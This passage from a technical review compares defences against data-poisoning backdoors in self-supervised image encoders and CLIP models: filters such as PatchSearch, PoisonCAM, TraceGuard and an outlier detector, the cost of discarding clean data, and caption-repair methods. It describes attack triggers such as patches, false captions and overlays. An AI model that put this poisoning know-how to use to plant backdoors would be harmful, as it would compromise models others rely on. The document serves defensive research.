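With ViT-B and 0.5% poison, PatchSearch is less accurate than i-CutMix, by 5.4 points on clean images and 7.7 on patched ones. When each is compared with a clean encoder trained the same way, however, PatchSearch falls only 0.1 points short on patched images, while i-CutMix falls 2.2 points short. The attack's success rate is also lower with PatchSearch, at 0.8% against 4.9% with i-CutMix.

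Qian and colleagues also found that i-CutMix alone was more accurate than PatchSearch. They tested only the Rottweiler, at both poison rates, and their own run of PatchSearch performed worse than the original. But i-CutMix was also more accurate in Tejankar and colleagues' results for the Rottweiler, by 5.2 points on clean images and 5.7 on patched ones, although it left 268 false positives compared with PatchSearch's 24.

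A developer can combine filtering with i-CutMix. Filtering the data and then retraining with i-CutMix gave 75.2% clean accuracy, 74.2% patched accuracy and 0.4% attack success, almost the same as a clean encoder trained with i-CutMix. At 1.0% poison, adding the filter to i-CutMix raised patched accuracy from 70.2% to 74.0% and cut attack success from 8.8% to 0.8%. For a developer who would use i-CutMix anyway, the benefit of filtering is these gains, which are smaller than the 17.6-point recovery in the first row. Qian and colleagues also got their highest accuracy by combining i-CutMix with PoisonCAM.

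The combination also did much better than fine-tuning a backdoored encoder on clean labelled images. Fine-tuning left 686 false positives, while the combination left 19 with a linear probe and 17 when Tejankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the retrained encoder. They also compared the filtered MoCo v3 encoder with a masked autoencoder, which resists the attack without filtering. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, the filtered encoder reached 78.2% accuracy on clean images and 76.8% on patched ones, compared with 65.7% and 53.8% for the masked autoencoder. With 10% of the labels, the gap on clean images shrank to 0.9 points, but the filtered encoder still led by 7.4 points on patched images. Some of this lead comes from i-CutMix, which only the MoCo v3 encoder had.

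The comparison with distillation uses ResNet-18, MoCo v2 and a poison rate of 1.0%. Tejankar and colleagues took all the figures except PatchSearch's from Saha and colleagues.

| Encoder | Trusted images, as a share of the training set | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | False positives on patched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All | 49.9% | 47.0% | 23 |
| Backdoored | None | 50.1% | 31.8% | 1,683 |
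| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 42.0% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 35.7% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 29.4% | 54 |
| PatchSearch | None | 49.4% | 45.9% | 50 |

Distillation on a quarter of the data blocked the attack slightly better than PatchSearch, with 12 fewer false positives, a difference of only 0.2 points in attack success. PatchSearch was almost five points more accurate on clean images. Most of distillation's drop in accuracy probably comes from having too few images to learn from, because its accuracy falls steeply as the trusted set shrinks. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off with a stronger attack, where distillation on 5% to 25% of the data cut attack success below 1% but significantly reduced clean accuracy.

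This comparison covers only an early form of distillation. The results for MIMIC and SSLDefender come from other data, so they can't be compared with these.

### PoisonCAM's comparison

Qian and colleagues compared PoisonCAM with PatchSearch on ImageNet-100 and STL-10, which has 500 training images in each of ten classes. They used ViT-B and MoCo v3 throughout. They ran the official PatchSearch code themselves because Tejankar and colleagues had not released their trained models. For each attack, they gave both filters the same backdoored encoder, which makes the comparison fair in that respect.

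| Dataset and poison rate | Defence | Clean accuracy | Patched accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, 0.5% | None | 69.3% | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| | PatchSearch | 66.9% | 58.5% | 4.8% |
| | PoisonCAM | 69.7% | 63.2% | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100, 1.0% | None | 69.2% | 37.0% | 50.4% |
| | PatchSearch | 67.4% | 60.6% | 2.0% |
| | PoisonCAM | 69.2% | 62.7% | 1.1% |
| STL-10, 5.0% | None | 63.7% | 45.3% | 31.7% |
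| | PatchSearch | 62.8% | 46.4% | 5.1% |
| | PoisonCAM | 64.0% | 51.9% | 4.1% |

PoisonCAM's lead over PatchSearch in clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 is too consistent to be chance. At 0.5% poison, it was ahead in nine of the ten categories, all but gas mask, and by as much as 5.4 points for pickup truck. Its lower average attack success rate is due mostly to two categories where PatchSearch failed badly, leaving success rates of 24.5% for laptop and 15.1% for pirate ship. Over the other eight, PatchSearch averaged 1.0% and PoisonCAM 0.6%.

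PoisonCAM's encoder also scored 0.4 points higher on clean images than the undefended one. This is weak evidence that filtering improves an encoder, because the difference ranged from a gain of 1.8 points for the tabby cat to a loss of 1.0 for the pirate ship, and it disappeared at the 1.0% poison rate.

Qian and colleagues did not train a clean encoder, so their results don't show directly how close PoisonCAM came to full recovery. The drop in accuracy between clean and patched images gives a rough idea. Tejankar and colleagues' clean encoder lost 5.9 points. In Qian and colleagues' comparison at 0.5% poison, PoisonCAM lost 6.5 and PatchSearch lost 8.4. PoisonCAM therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the extra drop caused by poisoning.

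The STL-10 results are harder to interpret because they include no clean encoder for comparison. With the car as target, PatchSearch cut attack success from 41.3% to 3.3%, yet patched accuracy slipped from 41.2% to 40.8%. The retrained encoder rarely misclassified other objects as cars, but it made about as many mistakes on patched images as before. The square may hide too much of these images for any defence to do much better. Testing a clean encoder with the same square would show whether it does.

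### The disputed baseline

PoisonCAM's lead comes from a comparison in which PatchSearch did far worse than its developers had reported. To see how far apart the runs are, it helps to estimate how many clean images each one deleted. If a filter deletes R images, and the P poisoned images in the dataset include a share r that it finds, then

$$\text{clean images lost} = R - rP$$

At 0.5% poison, the dataset contains about 650 poisoned images (P). When Qian and colleagues ran PatchSearch, the filter deleted 12,807.5 images on average, with a recall of 84.4%, so it removed about 549 poisoned images and about 12,260 clean ones. These estimates use recall because the number of poisoned images is nearly the same in every category. The published precision of 5.4% is less suitable because it is an average over categories, so a category with few deletions counts as much as one with many. Multiplying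 it by the average number of deletions would give 692 poisoned images, more than the dataset contains.

| Poison rate | Filter | Images deleted | Recall | Precision | Clean images lost, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, original | 1,567.0 | 98.8% | 48.3% | 925 |
| | PatchSearch, rerun | 12,807.5 | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,260 |
| | PoisonCAM | 1,570.8 | 98.7% | 49.3% | 930 |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, original | 2,368.3 | 99.0% | 59.5% | 1,080 |
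| | PatchSearch, rerun | 10,740.7 | 99.0% | 20.9% | 9,450 |
| | PoisonCAM | 2,214.9 | 99.1% | 64.3% | 930 |

All six rows use ViT-B, MoCo v3 and the same ten target categories. At 0.5% poison, the original PatchSearch and PoisonCAM perform almost equally, and their total deletions differ by about four images. The PatchSearch rerun removed about 13 times as many clean images as either and still missed roughly 100 poisoned ones. PoisonCAM's claimed advantage therefore depends on comparing it with the rerun. Compared with the results Tejankar and colleagues published, PoisonCAM has no clear lead in recall, and it leads in precision by one point at the lower poison rate and about five at the higher one.

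The same split appears on STL-10, where the poisoned set has about 250 images. PatchSearch deleted 744 images, about 500 of them clean, with 98.5% recall. PoisonCAM deleted 332, about 85 of them clean, with 99.1% recall. No original PatchSearch results exist on STL-10 to check these figures against.

The runs differ even before the poison classifier is trained. For the Rottweiler at 0.5% poison, Tejankar and colleagues report that all 20 of the highest-scoring images were poisoned. When Qian and colleagues ran the code, only 10% were, so 18 of the 20 patches used to train their classifier came from clean images.

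Qian and colleagues blame their poor results on Grad-CAM's misplaced heat maps. This explains their own run, but not why the same method had worked so well before with the same nominal settings. Neither team's results identify the cause of the difference.

A weak backdoor would make poisoned images harder to find, as it did with MoCo v2, but it can't explain the Rottweiler result. With Qian and colleagues' encoder, 63.9% of triggered images were classified as Rottweilers, compared with 28.5% with Tejankar and colleagues' encoder. The two teams therefore searched with encoders that were not equivalent, even though they reported the same architecture, training method and poison rate. The most direct check would be to run both filters on both teams' poisoned datasets and encoders.

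It is not unusual in this field for results to change this much between laboratories. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments, mostly to see whether published defences still work under other conditions. Effectiveness varied substantially with the dataset, the architecture and the attack. They also criticise how researchers choose settings for the methods they compare. Their experiments cover classifiers trained with labels and include neither PatchSearch nor PoisonCAM, so they can't show which of the two PatchSearch runs is more typical.

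Chen and colleagues got an even worse result when they ran PatchSearch against their Noisy Alignment attack. It deleted 38,710 images with one pretraining method and 28,666 with another, but only about 1% of the deleted images were poisoned, and it found less than half of the poison. This may not support the rerun, because their poisoned images combine a picture of the target with an unrelated picture that carries the trigger, and PatchSearch may fail on those for other reasons.

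### Controls the comparisons lack

Qian and colleagues attribute the retrained encoder's lower accuracy to the clean images that PatchSearch deleted. This is plausible, since the rerun discarded nearly a tenth of the dataset, but they did not test it. They could have done so by deleting the same number of images at random and pretraining again. If random deletion also lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points, the quantity of data would explain the loss. A smaller loss would suggest that the filter removes images that contribute more to accuracy than most, such as those with distinctive small objects.

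Tejankar and colleagues did not run this control either. Neither team trained an encoder on the data with exactly the poisoned images removed, and that encoder is the real target of filtering. The clean encoder in Tejankar and colleagues' tables is a slightly different standard, because it was trained on the original versions of the poisoned images, which filtering cannot restore. At a poison rate of 0.5%, its training data included twice as many clean images of the target category as a perfect filter would leave. Exact deletion would separate three possible causes of a shortfall: missed poison, clean images removed by mistake, and the loss of the poisoned images themselves.

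The other gap is that Tejankar and colleagues report no repeated pretraining on the same data. Their five seeds vary only the linear probe. Qian and colleagues average over five independent runs with different seeds, but do not specify whether each run included pretraining. The ten categories partly make up for this, because each has its own encoder. They are enough to establish large effects, such as the recovery of patched accuracy, but not to show whether a retrained encoder is a few tenths of a point better or worse than a clean one.

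### A newer comparison

Chen and colleagues ran a more recent test in *DEFUSE*, published in August 2026. They poisoned 1% of the data and let each filter delete at most 10%, so a poor filter could not look effective by deleting a large share of the data. The table shows the results for Saha and colleagues' patch attack on a ResNet-18 encoder trained with SimSiam, a method that matches views without negative pairs.

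| Filter | Recall | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% | 51.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' outlier detector | 8.5% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| DeDe | 12.2% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| PatchSearch, without classifier | 23.1% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| DEFUSE, without classifier | 43.8% | 65.9% | 49.1% |
| PatchSearch, with classifier | 98.3% | 66.5% | 0.9% |
| DEFUSE, with classifier | 99.8% | 65.8% | 0.1% |

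Filters that found less than half of the poison gave almost no protection, and in three of the four cases the retrained encoder was more vulnerable than the undefended one. Removing some poison should not strengthen a backdoor, so these increases probably reflect variation between pretraining runs. If so, attack success can vary by many points by chance when much of the poison remains. The two filters with nearly complete recall reduced attack success to less than 1%.

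The classifier was decisive for both methods, which supports PatchSearch's design of using a few top-ranked images to learn what the trigger looks like. However, Chen and colleagues trained it with 10,000 clean images, which the original PatchSearch doesn't have. PatchSearch's recall of 98.3% matches what Tejankar and colleagues reported, but doesn't confirm that the method reaches that level without those images.

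*DEFUSE* doesn't include PoisonCAM among the filters it tests, so the disagreement over the baseline remains. It also has no clean encoder for comparison. The retrained encoders resist the attack and keep their accuracy on ordinary images, but *DEFUSE* doesn't report patched accuracy, so it is unclear how often they classify triggered images correctly.

The filters ranked very differently when Chen and colleagues attacked an image-text model with false captions. PatchSearch found only 26.9% of the poison even with the classifier, and the attack still succeeded 93.0% of the time after retraining. Huang and colleagues' outlier detector, the weakest filter in the table, found 93.8% of the poison and reduced attack success to 2.1%. DEFUSE found 92.6% without the classifier and reduced attack success to zero.

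## How much does discarding clean data cost?

All the filters in these comparisons delete some clean images along with the poisoned ones. PatchSearch removed about one clean image for every poisoned one in the original tests, and about 22 in Qian and colleagues' rerun. On web data, where an attacker may need to alter only one sample in 10,000, the ratio of clean to poisoned deletions can reach a thousand to one. How much this matters depends on what the model would have learned from the deleted clean samples.

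### Setting the threshold

Most filters give each sample a score for how suspicious it looks, and the defender deletes everything above a threshold t. Suppose P of the N samples in a dataset carry poison. At threshold t, the filter removes a share r(t) of the poisoned samples (its recall) and a share f(t) of the clean ones (its false positive rate). Then

$$\text{poisons left} = (1-r(t))\,P \qquad\qquad \text{clean samples lost} = f(t)\,(N-P)$$

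A stricter threshold raises both r and f, so it removes more poisons but also more clean data. Because P is usually tiny compared with N, even a small f can discard far more clean samples than there are poisons. In a dataset of 2.3 million samples, a false positive rate of 1% discards about 23,000 clean samples, while the dataset may contain only 230 poisons.

A defender can't calculate either quantity without knowing which samples are poisoned. The simplest workaround is to delete a fixed share of the dataset, starting with the highest-scoring samples.

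### Why rare poisons stand out

Huang and colleagues have tested this approach in the most detail, using image-text data. They first train a CLIP model on the suspect data in the usual way. Because the poisoned images share a trigger, the model maps them close together and far from everything else.

DIFT searches for poisoned images in dense groups. Huang and colleagues look in sparse regions instead, because they compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs rather than the whole dataset. At a poison rate of 0.01%, such a batch contains 0.2 poisoned pairs on average. A poisoned image therefore rarely shares its batch with another, and its nearest neighbours are distant clean samples.

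Their main measure of this isolation is the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF):

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\,\in\,NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here k-dist(q) is the distance from image q to its k-th nearest neighbour, and NN_k(q) is the set of its k nearest neighbours. The default k is 16, but this invented example uses k = 3 for simplicity. A poisoned image lies 0.90 from its third-nearest neighbour. Its three neighbours are ordinary images in a crowded area, and their own third-neighbour distances are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.45. Dividing 0.90 by each of these distances gives 3, 3 and 2, so the poisoned image's score is the average, 2.67. A clean image in the same area has a third-neighbour distance of 0.36, and its neighbours have distances of 0.36, 0.30 and 0.40, so its score is 1.03.

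Dividing by the neighbours' own distances keeps the scores of some unusual clean images low. If an image lies 0.90 from its third neighbour, but its neighbours are similarly isolated, at 0.90, 0.75 and 1.00, its score is also 1.03. For the filtering experiments, Huang and colleagues used a variant called DAO, which raises each ratio to a power that depends on the estimated number of dimensions in which the neighbouring data varies. The two measures gave almost identical results with their ResNet-50 encoder.

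Isolation depends on the poison being rare. At a poison rate of 10%, a batch holds about 205 poisoned images, which can be one another's neighbours. SLOF did little better than guessing at this rate until Huang and colleagues raised k to 256. They consider such rates unrealistic for web data and cite an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of a web dataset would cost about $10, while poisoning 0.1% would cost $10,000.

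### What the detector found

Huang and colleagues used CC3M, but could download only 2.3 million pairs because many links had expired. They poisoned 0.01% to 0.1% of the data, usually with "banana" as the target, and trained CLIP with either a ResNet-50 or a transformer (ViT-B-16) as the image encoder.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for detection, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It also shows how much clean data a defender would lose by setting the threshold to catch 95% of the poison. All figures are for SLOF.

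| Attack | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, ViT-B-16 | Clean data lost at 95% recall, ResNet-50 | Clean data lost at 95% recall, ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, false captions | 99.9% | 96.4% | 0.3% | 22.9% |
| Patch, true captions ("clean-label") | 97.1% | 71.5% | 11.2% | 79.1% |
| Photo filter | 99.6% | 97.7% | 0.3% | 12.8% |
| Slight warping | 99.9% | 96.6% | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.9% | 88.4% | 0.03% | 62.7% |
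| Periodic pattern | 99.7% | 97.3% | 0.04% | 13.0% |
| Three triggers, one target | 99.7% | 96.6% | 0.2% | 21.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 98.7% | 86.2% | 4.4% | 56.1% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | >99.9% | 98.5% | 0.06% | 5.7% |

A high AUC can still mean many false alarms. For the patch attack on ResNet-50, the AUC is 99.86%, so on average 0.14% of clean pairs outscore a poisoned one. That is about 3,200 clean pairs in this dataset, which contains only 230 poisoned pairs. For the clean-label attack on ViT-B-16, about 656,000 clean pairs outscore the average poisoned one, and no threshold gives an acceptable result.

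The clean-label attack puts the patch only on pictures whose captions already mention the target. It succeeded 95.0% of the time against ResNet-50 but only 19.0% against ViT-B-16, so the detector may have had little to find there. A weak backdoor doesn't explain SLOF's AUC of only 88.4% on the faint overlay, which succeeded 95.8% of the time against ViT-B-16. The plain distance to the 16th neighbour reached an AUC of 99.7% on the same attack. Huang and colleagues suggest filtering with ResNet-50 and then training whichever encoder the developer wants, much as Tejankar and colleagues used an easily attacked model for detection.

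The same detector did much worse in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), where it found an average of 7.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets. On a patch attack, it found 4.8% of the poison and removed 5.0% of the clean data, which is no better than deleting at random. But *DEFUSE* (Chen and colleagues) reports 93.8% recall on patches with false captions. No one has explained the gap, so the costs below apply to a case where detection worked well.

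### Removing a tenth of the data

Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a new ResNet-50 CLIP model on the rest. For the patch attack, they deleted about 230,000 pairs to remove about 230 poisoned ones, so at least 99.9% of the deleted pairs were clean.

The test was zero-shot classification, in which the model labels a picture by choosing the closest caption from a set that includes captions such as "a photo of a banana". On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%, and attack success fell from 100% to 0%.

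Removing 1% of the data, or 23,000 pairs, was enough to stop the patch attack, and Huang and colleagues find that removing 5% is enough for most other triggers. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to remove 5%, even though most of the extra deletions may be unnecessary.

Even discarding 10% did not always stop the attack. The photo-filter attack still succeeded 9.6% of the time, and the attack with three triggers and several targets succeeded 15.0% of the time. Poor detection can't explain the photo-filter result, because the detector could find 95% of that poison by deleting only 0.3% of the clean data, so at most about 115 of 2,300 poisoned pairs can have remained. In the clean-label attack, more than 80 of about 1,600 poisons must have remained, yet its success rate was zero. The number of poisons left is therefore a poor guide to whether a backdoor survives, and the defender can't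 set the threshold by recall alone.

The next table compares filtering against RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, the two training methods that keep the poisoned pairs. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy on clean images, then attack success.

| Training | Patch | Clean-label patch | Photo filter | Faint overlay | Three triggers, several targets | One chosen image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all data | 17.0%, 100% | 17.1%, 95.0% | 16.7%, 78.7% | 16.8%, 75.9% | 16.2%, 74.7% | 16.8%, 100% |
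| RoCLIP, all data | 12.8%, 0.1% | 12.7%, 0% | 12.5%, 14.6% | 12.2%, 51.4% | 12.2%, 13.9% | 15.2%, 100% |
| SafeCLIP, all data | 17.2%, 0% | 17.0%, 19.9% | 16.7%, 54.5% | 17.6%, 53.6% | 17.1%, 30.9% | 17.2%, 100% |
| CLIP, filtered | 16.2%, 0% | 16.7%, 0% | 16.1%, 9.6% | 15.8%, 0.6% | 16.4%, 15.0% | 16.3%, 0% |
| CLIP with extra loss, filtered | 17.4%, 0% | 17.5%, 0% | 17.4%, 0.3% | 17.5%, 0% | 17.6%, 0.2% | 17.7%, 0% |

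RoCLIP keeps every pair and still loses about four points of accuracy in most columns, far more than filtering does. SafeCLIP keeps its accuracy but fails to stop several attacks. Yang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0% for SafeCLIP at similar poison rates, so this is another case in which a method did worse when researchers with a competing method tested it.

The last row adds a loss that matches images with similar images, as RoCLIP and SafeCLIP also do. It raises accuracy by about a point and nearly eliminates the remaining attacks. Huang and colleagues didn't train with this loss on the unfiltered data, so the row doesn't show how much deletion lowered accuracy. It does suggest that a developer can gain more accuracy by changing the training method than they lose by deleting data.

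### Does the deletion do no harm?

Huang and colleagues conclude that deleting a tenth of the data does not significantly affect clean performance, and their zero-shot results support this. Over nine attacks, average accuracy on ImageNet fell from 16.6% to 16.4%. Over seven test datasets, including ImageNet, the average changed by 0.1 points.

The linear probe results look worse. In the test with three triggers and one target, average accuracy over the seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, with drops from 54.4% to 47.1% on Food101 and from 74.2% to 68.0% on CIFAR-10. This could be one unlucky pretraining run, because the averages in the other seven tests changed by between +0.2 and −1.1 points. The decline on the ImageNet probe is less likely to be chance, because accuracy fell in all eight tests, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. If deletion made no difference, all eight results would move in the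 same direction only about once in 128 times.

The models were also weak to begin with. A model with 17% zero-shot accuracy can't lose much ability on rare categories that it never learned to recognise. The fall from 17.0% to 16.2% is a loss of nearly 5% of its correct answers. A model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs might lose less from discarding the same share of its data, since it would have more examples of everything, or it might lose knowledge of rare subjects that the small model never had.

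As in the PatchSearch and PoisonCAM tests, no model was trained with the same number of samples deleted at random. Two later papers include such controls.

On small, tidy datasets, a good filter barely reduces accuracy. *SCR* (2026) describes a filter for labelled images and compares it with deleting exactly the poisoned samples and with training on the full clean dataset. The three models reached 94.6%, 94.9% and 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 74.8%, 74.6% and 74.5% on CIFAR-100. Deleting the same number of random images from each class left attack success at 93.6% and 66.5%, respectively.

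Li and colleagues ran similar controls on image-text models. In a BadCLIP test, clean accuracy stayed between 57.9% and 58.4% whether they deleted nothing, a random sample, the poison alone, or the samples their filter chose. Results were stranger for some attacks on models that write text about pictures. With the Shadowcast attack, for example, filtering lowered clean accuracy from 90.2% to 72.0%, but lost clean data doesn't explain the drop. Deleting only the poison lowered accuracy to 69.5%, while deleting random clean samples raised it to 93.0%, so the poisoned samples had evidently been helping the model with the clean task.

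The same experiments suggest that discarding clean data may also strengthen the backdoor. With an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, deleting random clean samples raised attack success from 81.2% to 94.4%, perhaps because the poison then made up more of the data. Deleting samples lowers the share of poison only if the filter's recall exceeds its false positive rate. Li and colleagues' filter met this condition, finding 91% of the poison and deleting about 4% of the clean data, yet attack success after retraining was 91.7%. These figures come from single training runs.

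### Why a tenth of a web dataset can be nearly worthless

Some of the 230,000 pairs were already faulty before the attack. Huang and colleagues found placeholders reading "this image is no longer available" among the top-ranked images in CC3M. A website serves such a placeholder after it removes the original image, but the dataset keeps the old caption. Training on these pairs teaches the model to connect the same notice with hundreds of unrelated descriptions, so deleting them may even help.

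Huang and colleagues also found a picture of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Near-copies of it appear 798 times with the same caption and make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poison rate of the patch attack. A popular open-source model had learned this unintentional backdoor. To confirm it, they searched for a pattern that would make the model match any image to the cake caption. When they pasted the pattern onto ImageNet pictures, it worked 92.4% of the time on their own model and 98.9% on the open-source one.

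An optimised pattern can fool many models that have no backdoor, so they repeated the search on their own model with "great white shark" as the target. Those patterns worked 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, whereas the shark searches started from random noise. Still, the difference is large, and a filter that removes the cake pictures is removing a real fault.

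Developers routinely discard much more than a tenth of the data they collect. *Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes an image-generation model, reports starting with about 10 billion image-text pairs and keeping about 1.3 billion. A backdoor filter would remove a smaller share, but from better data, because ordinary quality checks would already have caught many of the broken images and duplicates. If the filter then removes another 10%, the loss could be greater than in Huang and colleagues' tests.

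### Letting the data decide how much to delete

Discarding a fixed share of the data removes too many clean samples when there is little poison and leaves poison behind when there is a lot. TraceGuard, by Li and colleagues, is designed to estimate the amount of poison. It ranks all the image-caption pairs by five measures, such as how often a phrase recurs in the captions and whether images with similar content have similar text. Each pair's score, from 0 to 5, is the number of rankings that place it in the top tenth.

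TraceGuard then picks one ranking and considers deleting the top share p of it, for several values of p. The contrast c(S_p) is the average count inside the top share minus the average count outside it. The filter selects

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; p\,\big(c(S_p)-\gamma\big)$$

among the shares with a contrast of at least 1, with γ set to 2. Suppose the contrast is 4.0 for the top 5%, 3.5 for the top 10% and 2.5 for the top 20%. The values are 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10, 0.10 × 1.5 = 0.15 and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the filter chooses 10%. A further step may replace this set with one that shares a suspicious phrase, or with a smaller group at the very top of a ranking.

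On the 19 datasets, TraceGuard found 98.4% of the poison and deleted 5.4% of the clean data on average. It adapts how much data it deletes, and the advantage of this is clearest when there is a lot of poison. When the BadCLIP++ attack poisoned a fifth of the dataset, TraceGuard deleted 20.07% of the data and cut attack success from 99.2% to 4.0%, while deleting a fixed 5% left attack success at 97.6%.

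At four poison rates below 5%, however, TraceGuard deleted 10% of the data each time and found none of the BadCLIP++ poison, so the developer would have lost clean data and gained no protection. These low rates are also the realistic ones for web data, if the cost estimates that Huang and colleagues cite are right.

### Filtering data that was never poisoned

Most datasets that a cautious developer filters will contain no deliberate poison. Tejankar and colleagues therefore ran PatchSearch on the unpoisoned ImageNet-100. It deleted about 6,000 images, or 5% of the training set. After retraining on the remaining images, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2% on clean images and from 64.6% to 63.2% on patched images.

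When the dataset contained no poison, PatchSearch removed about six times as many clean images as it did with 0.5% poison. This is probably because it always trains its classifier on the top 20 patches. Without a real trigger in the dataset, these patches show ordinary things that happen to influence the encoder, and the classifier learns to flag similar content in other images.

The loss of 1.3 points is probably real. If accuracy varies between pretraining runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as it did among the ten retrained encoders, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.57 points, and the loss is more than twice that. For comparison, when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, the retrained encoder was 0.4 points less accurate than the backdoored one on clean images and 17.6 points more accurate on patched ones. A developer who thinks an attack is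 at all likely should find the 1.3-point loss acceptable.

The developer can sometimes avoid discarding clean data simply by looking at the 20 patches before training the classifier, and stopping if they show 20 different things. This rule isn't safe when the detection model learns backdoors poorly, as with MoCo v2, because the patches from a real attack can then look almost as varied.

TraceGuard does worse on clean data. It deleted 5% to 10% of each of three unpoisoned single-source datasets, and 20% of a mixture of four sources. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a high rank on several measures doesn't show that a sample is malicious.

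### Rare subjects and minority groups

A filter can discard much more clean data from some people or sources than from others, which an average doesn't show. In TraceGuard's clean mixture, all four sources contributed equally, but the filter deleted 5.7% of the pairs from one part of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with captions written for the dataset, and 41.4% of those from CC3M, whose captions come from the web.

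*Picket* (2020), an earlier work on cleaning tables of data, gives a simple measure for such differences. For each group G, it takes the share of clean samples that survive the filter:

$$\gamma_G = \frac{N_G^{\text{kept}}}{N_G^{\text{clean}}}$$

The difference in γ between two groups should be close to zero. γ is 94.3% for the COCO pairs and 58.6% for the CC3M pairs, a difference of almost 36 points. When *Picket* applied this measure to outlier filters on two demographic datasets, several filters favoured the majority group for certain attributes.

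Outlier detection may be especially likely to discard clean images of rare subjects. A bird species that appears in 0.01% of a dataset is as rare as the patch poison, so a random batch of 2,048 will usually contain at most one picture of it, and that picture's neighbours will all show something else. The picture may still be kept because it resembles other birds, whereas a triggered image is far from everything. A picture of a deep-sea animal or an unfamiliar script might have no similar images in the dataset. Li and colleagues note that unusual but harmless samples can receive extreme values, which is why TraceGuard checks for agreement among several rankings.

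The quality of the detection model also matters. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that keeping only the data a model selects exploits what the model has already learned, at the expense of diversity. A CLIP model with 17% zero-shot accuracy has learned little, and it may place a clean image badly because it was trained on too few like it.

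Neither Huang and colleagues nor Tejankar and colleagues report deletions by subject or by group, so the evidence on whether filtering removes some groups more than others comes from other kinds of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested filters that remove harmful text from the pretraining data of language models. All the filters based on rules or classifiers removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites earlier evidence that the blocklist used to build C4, a widely used text dataset, removes a disproportionate amount of African American Language. These filters are designed to remove offensive content, and a backdoor filter might behave quite differently. But they show that a filter can reduce a group's share of the data without its designers intending it, and a developer who checks only average accuracy would miss the change.

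Some developers compensate for rare subjects after filtering. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes finding rare named things in web captions and duplicating the text that mentions them, so that the model sees them often enough. *Mage-Flow* adds new pairs for rare objects and uncommon attributes. Duplication can't bring back a subject that the filter removed entirely. If an attacker chooses a rare target, duplication will also multiply any poisoned pairs that survive the filter.

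### Restoring samples instead of deleting them

A poisoned sample is mostly clean data. In Saha and colleagues' attack, the trigger is a square that covers 5% of a Rottweiler picture and leaves the rest intact. In an attack with false captions, the picture usually needs only a correct caption. Repairing suspect samples instead of discarding them would also make false positives much less harmful, since clean samples flagged by mistake would stay in the dataset.

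Several methods do this for images. Li and colleagues describe one, DataElixir, that reconstructs poisoned images with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, and gives them new labels. *SemPurify* (2026) argues that deletion can lose critical training data and proposes purifying images without knowing which are poisoned. It first uses an image-tagging model to record what each picture shows, both as tags and as a more detailed vector, then blurs or otherwise transforms the picture to break up a possible trigger. The method records the content first because blurring alone also destroys useful detail. Treating a whole dataset this way avoids the threshold but changes every clean image a little.

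For image-text data, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, replace captions instead of deleting pairs. Their method, OTCCLIP, develops RoCLIP's idea of matching each image to the best caption in a pool. RoCLIP compares a single vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. OTCCLIP compares parts of the picture with individual words, using the matching cost

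$$M = \min_{T}\;\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,C_{uv} + \lambda H(T)$$

C_uv is low when part u of the image is similar to word v, and T_uv is how much of that part the match assigns to that word. The entropy term λH(T) makes the best match easier to compute. For a cat picture with a small trigger and a caption about planes, most parts of the picture fit none of the words, so the sum of T_uv C_uv is high. A caption about a cat on a sofa gives a lower sum and replaces the original.

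Zhang and colleagues tested OTCCLIP on a million pairs from CC3M. Accuracy is the average over ten datasets.

| Training | Zero-shot accuracy | Linear-probe accuracy | Attack success, overlaid picture | Attack success, one chosen image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10.4% | 48.8% | 99.3% | 93.8% |
| RoCLIP | 9.3% | 54.7% | 23.7% | 56.3% |
| SafeCLIP | 11.7% | 51.3% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| OTCCLIP | 13.1% | 56.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

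They attribute SafeCLIP's lower accuracy to its underuse of clean data. At a poison rate of 0.5%, they say, it puts more than 70% of the clean pairs in its risky set, where images train only the image encoder and captions train only the text encoder. A model may therefore not get full use of its clean data even when every sample stays in the dataset.

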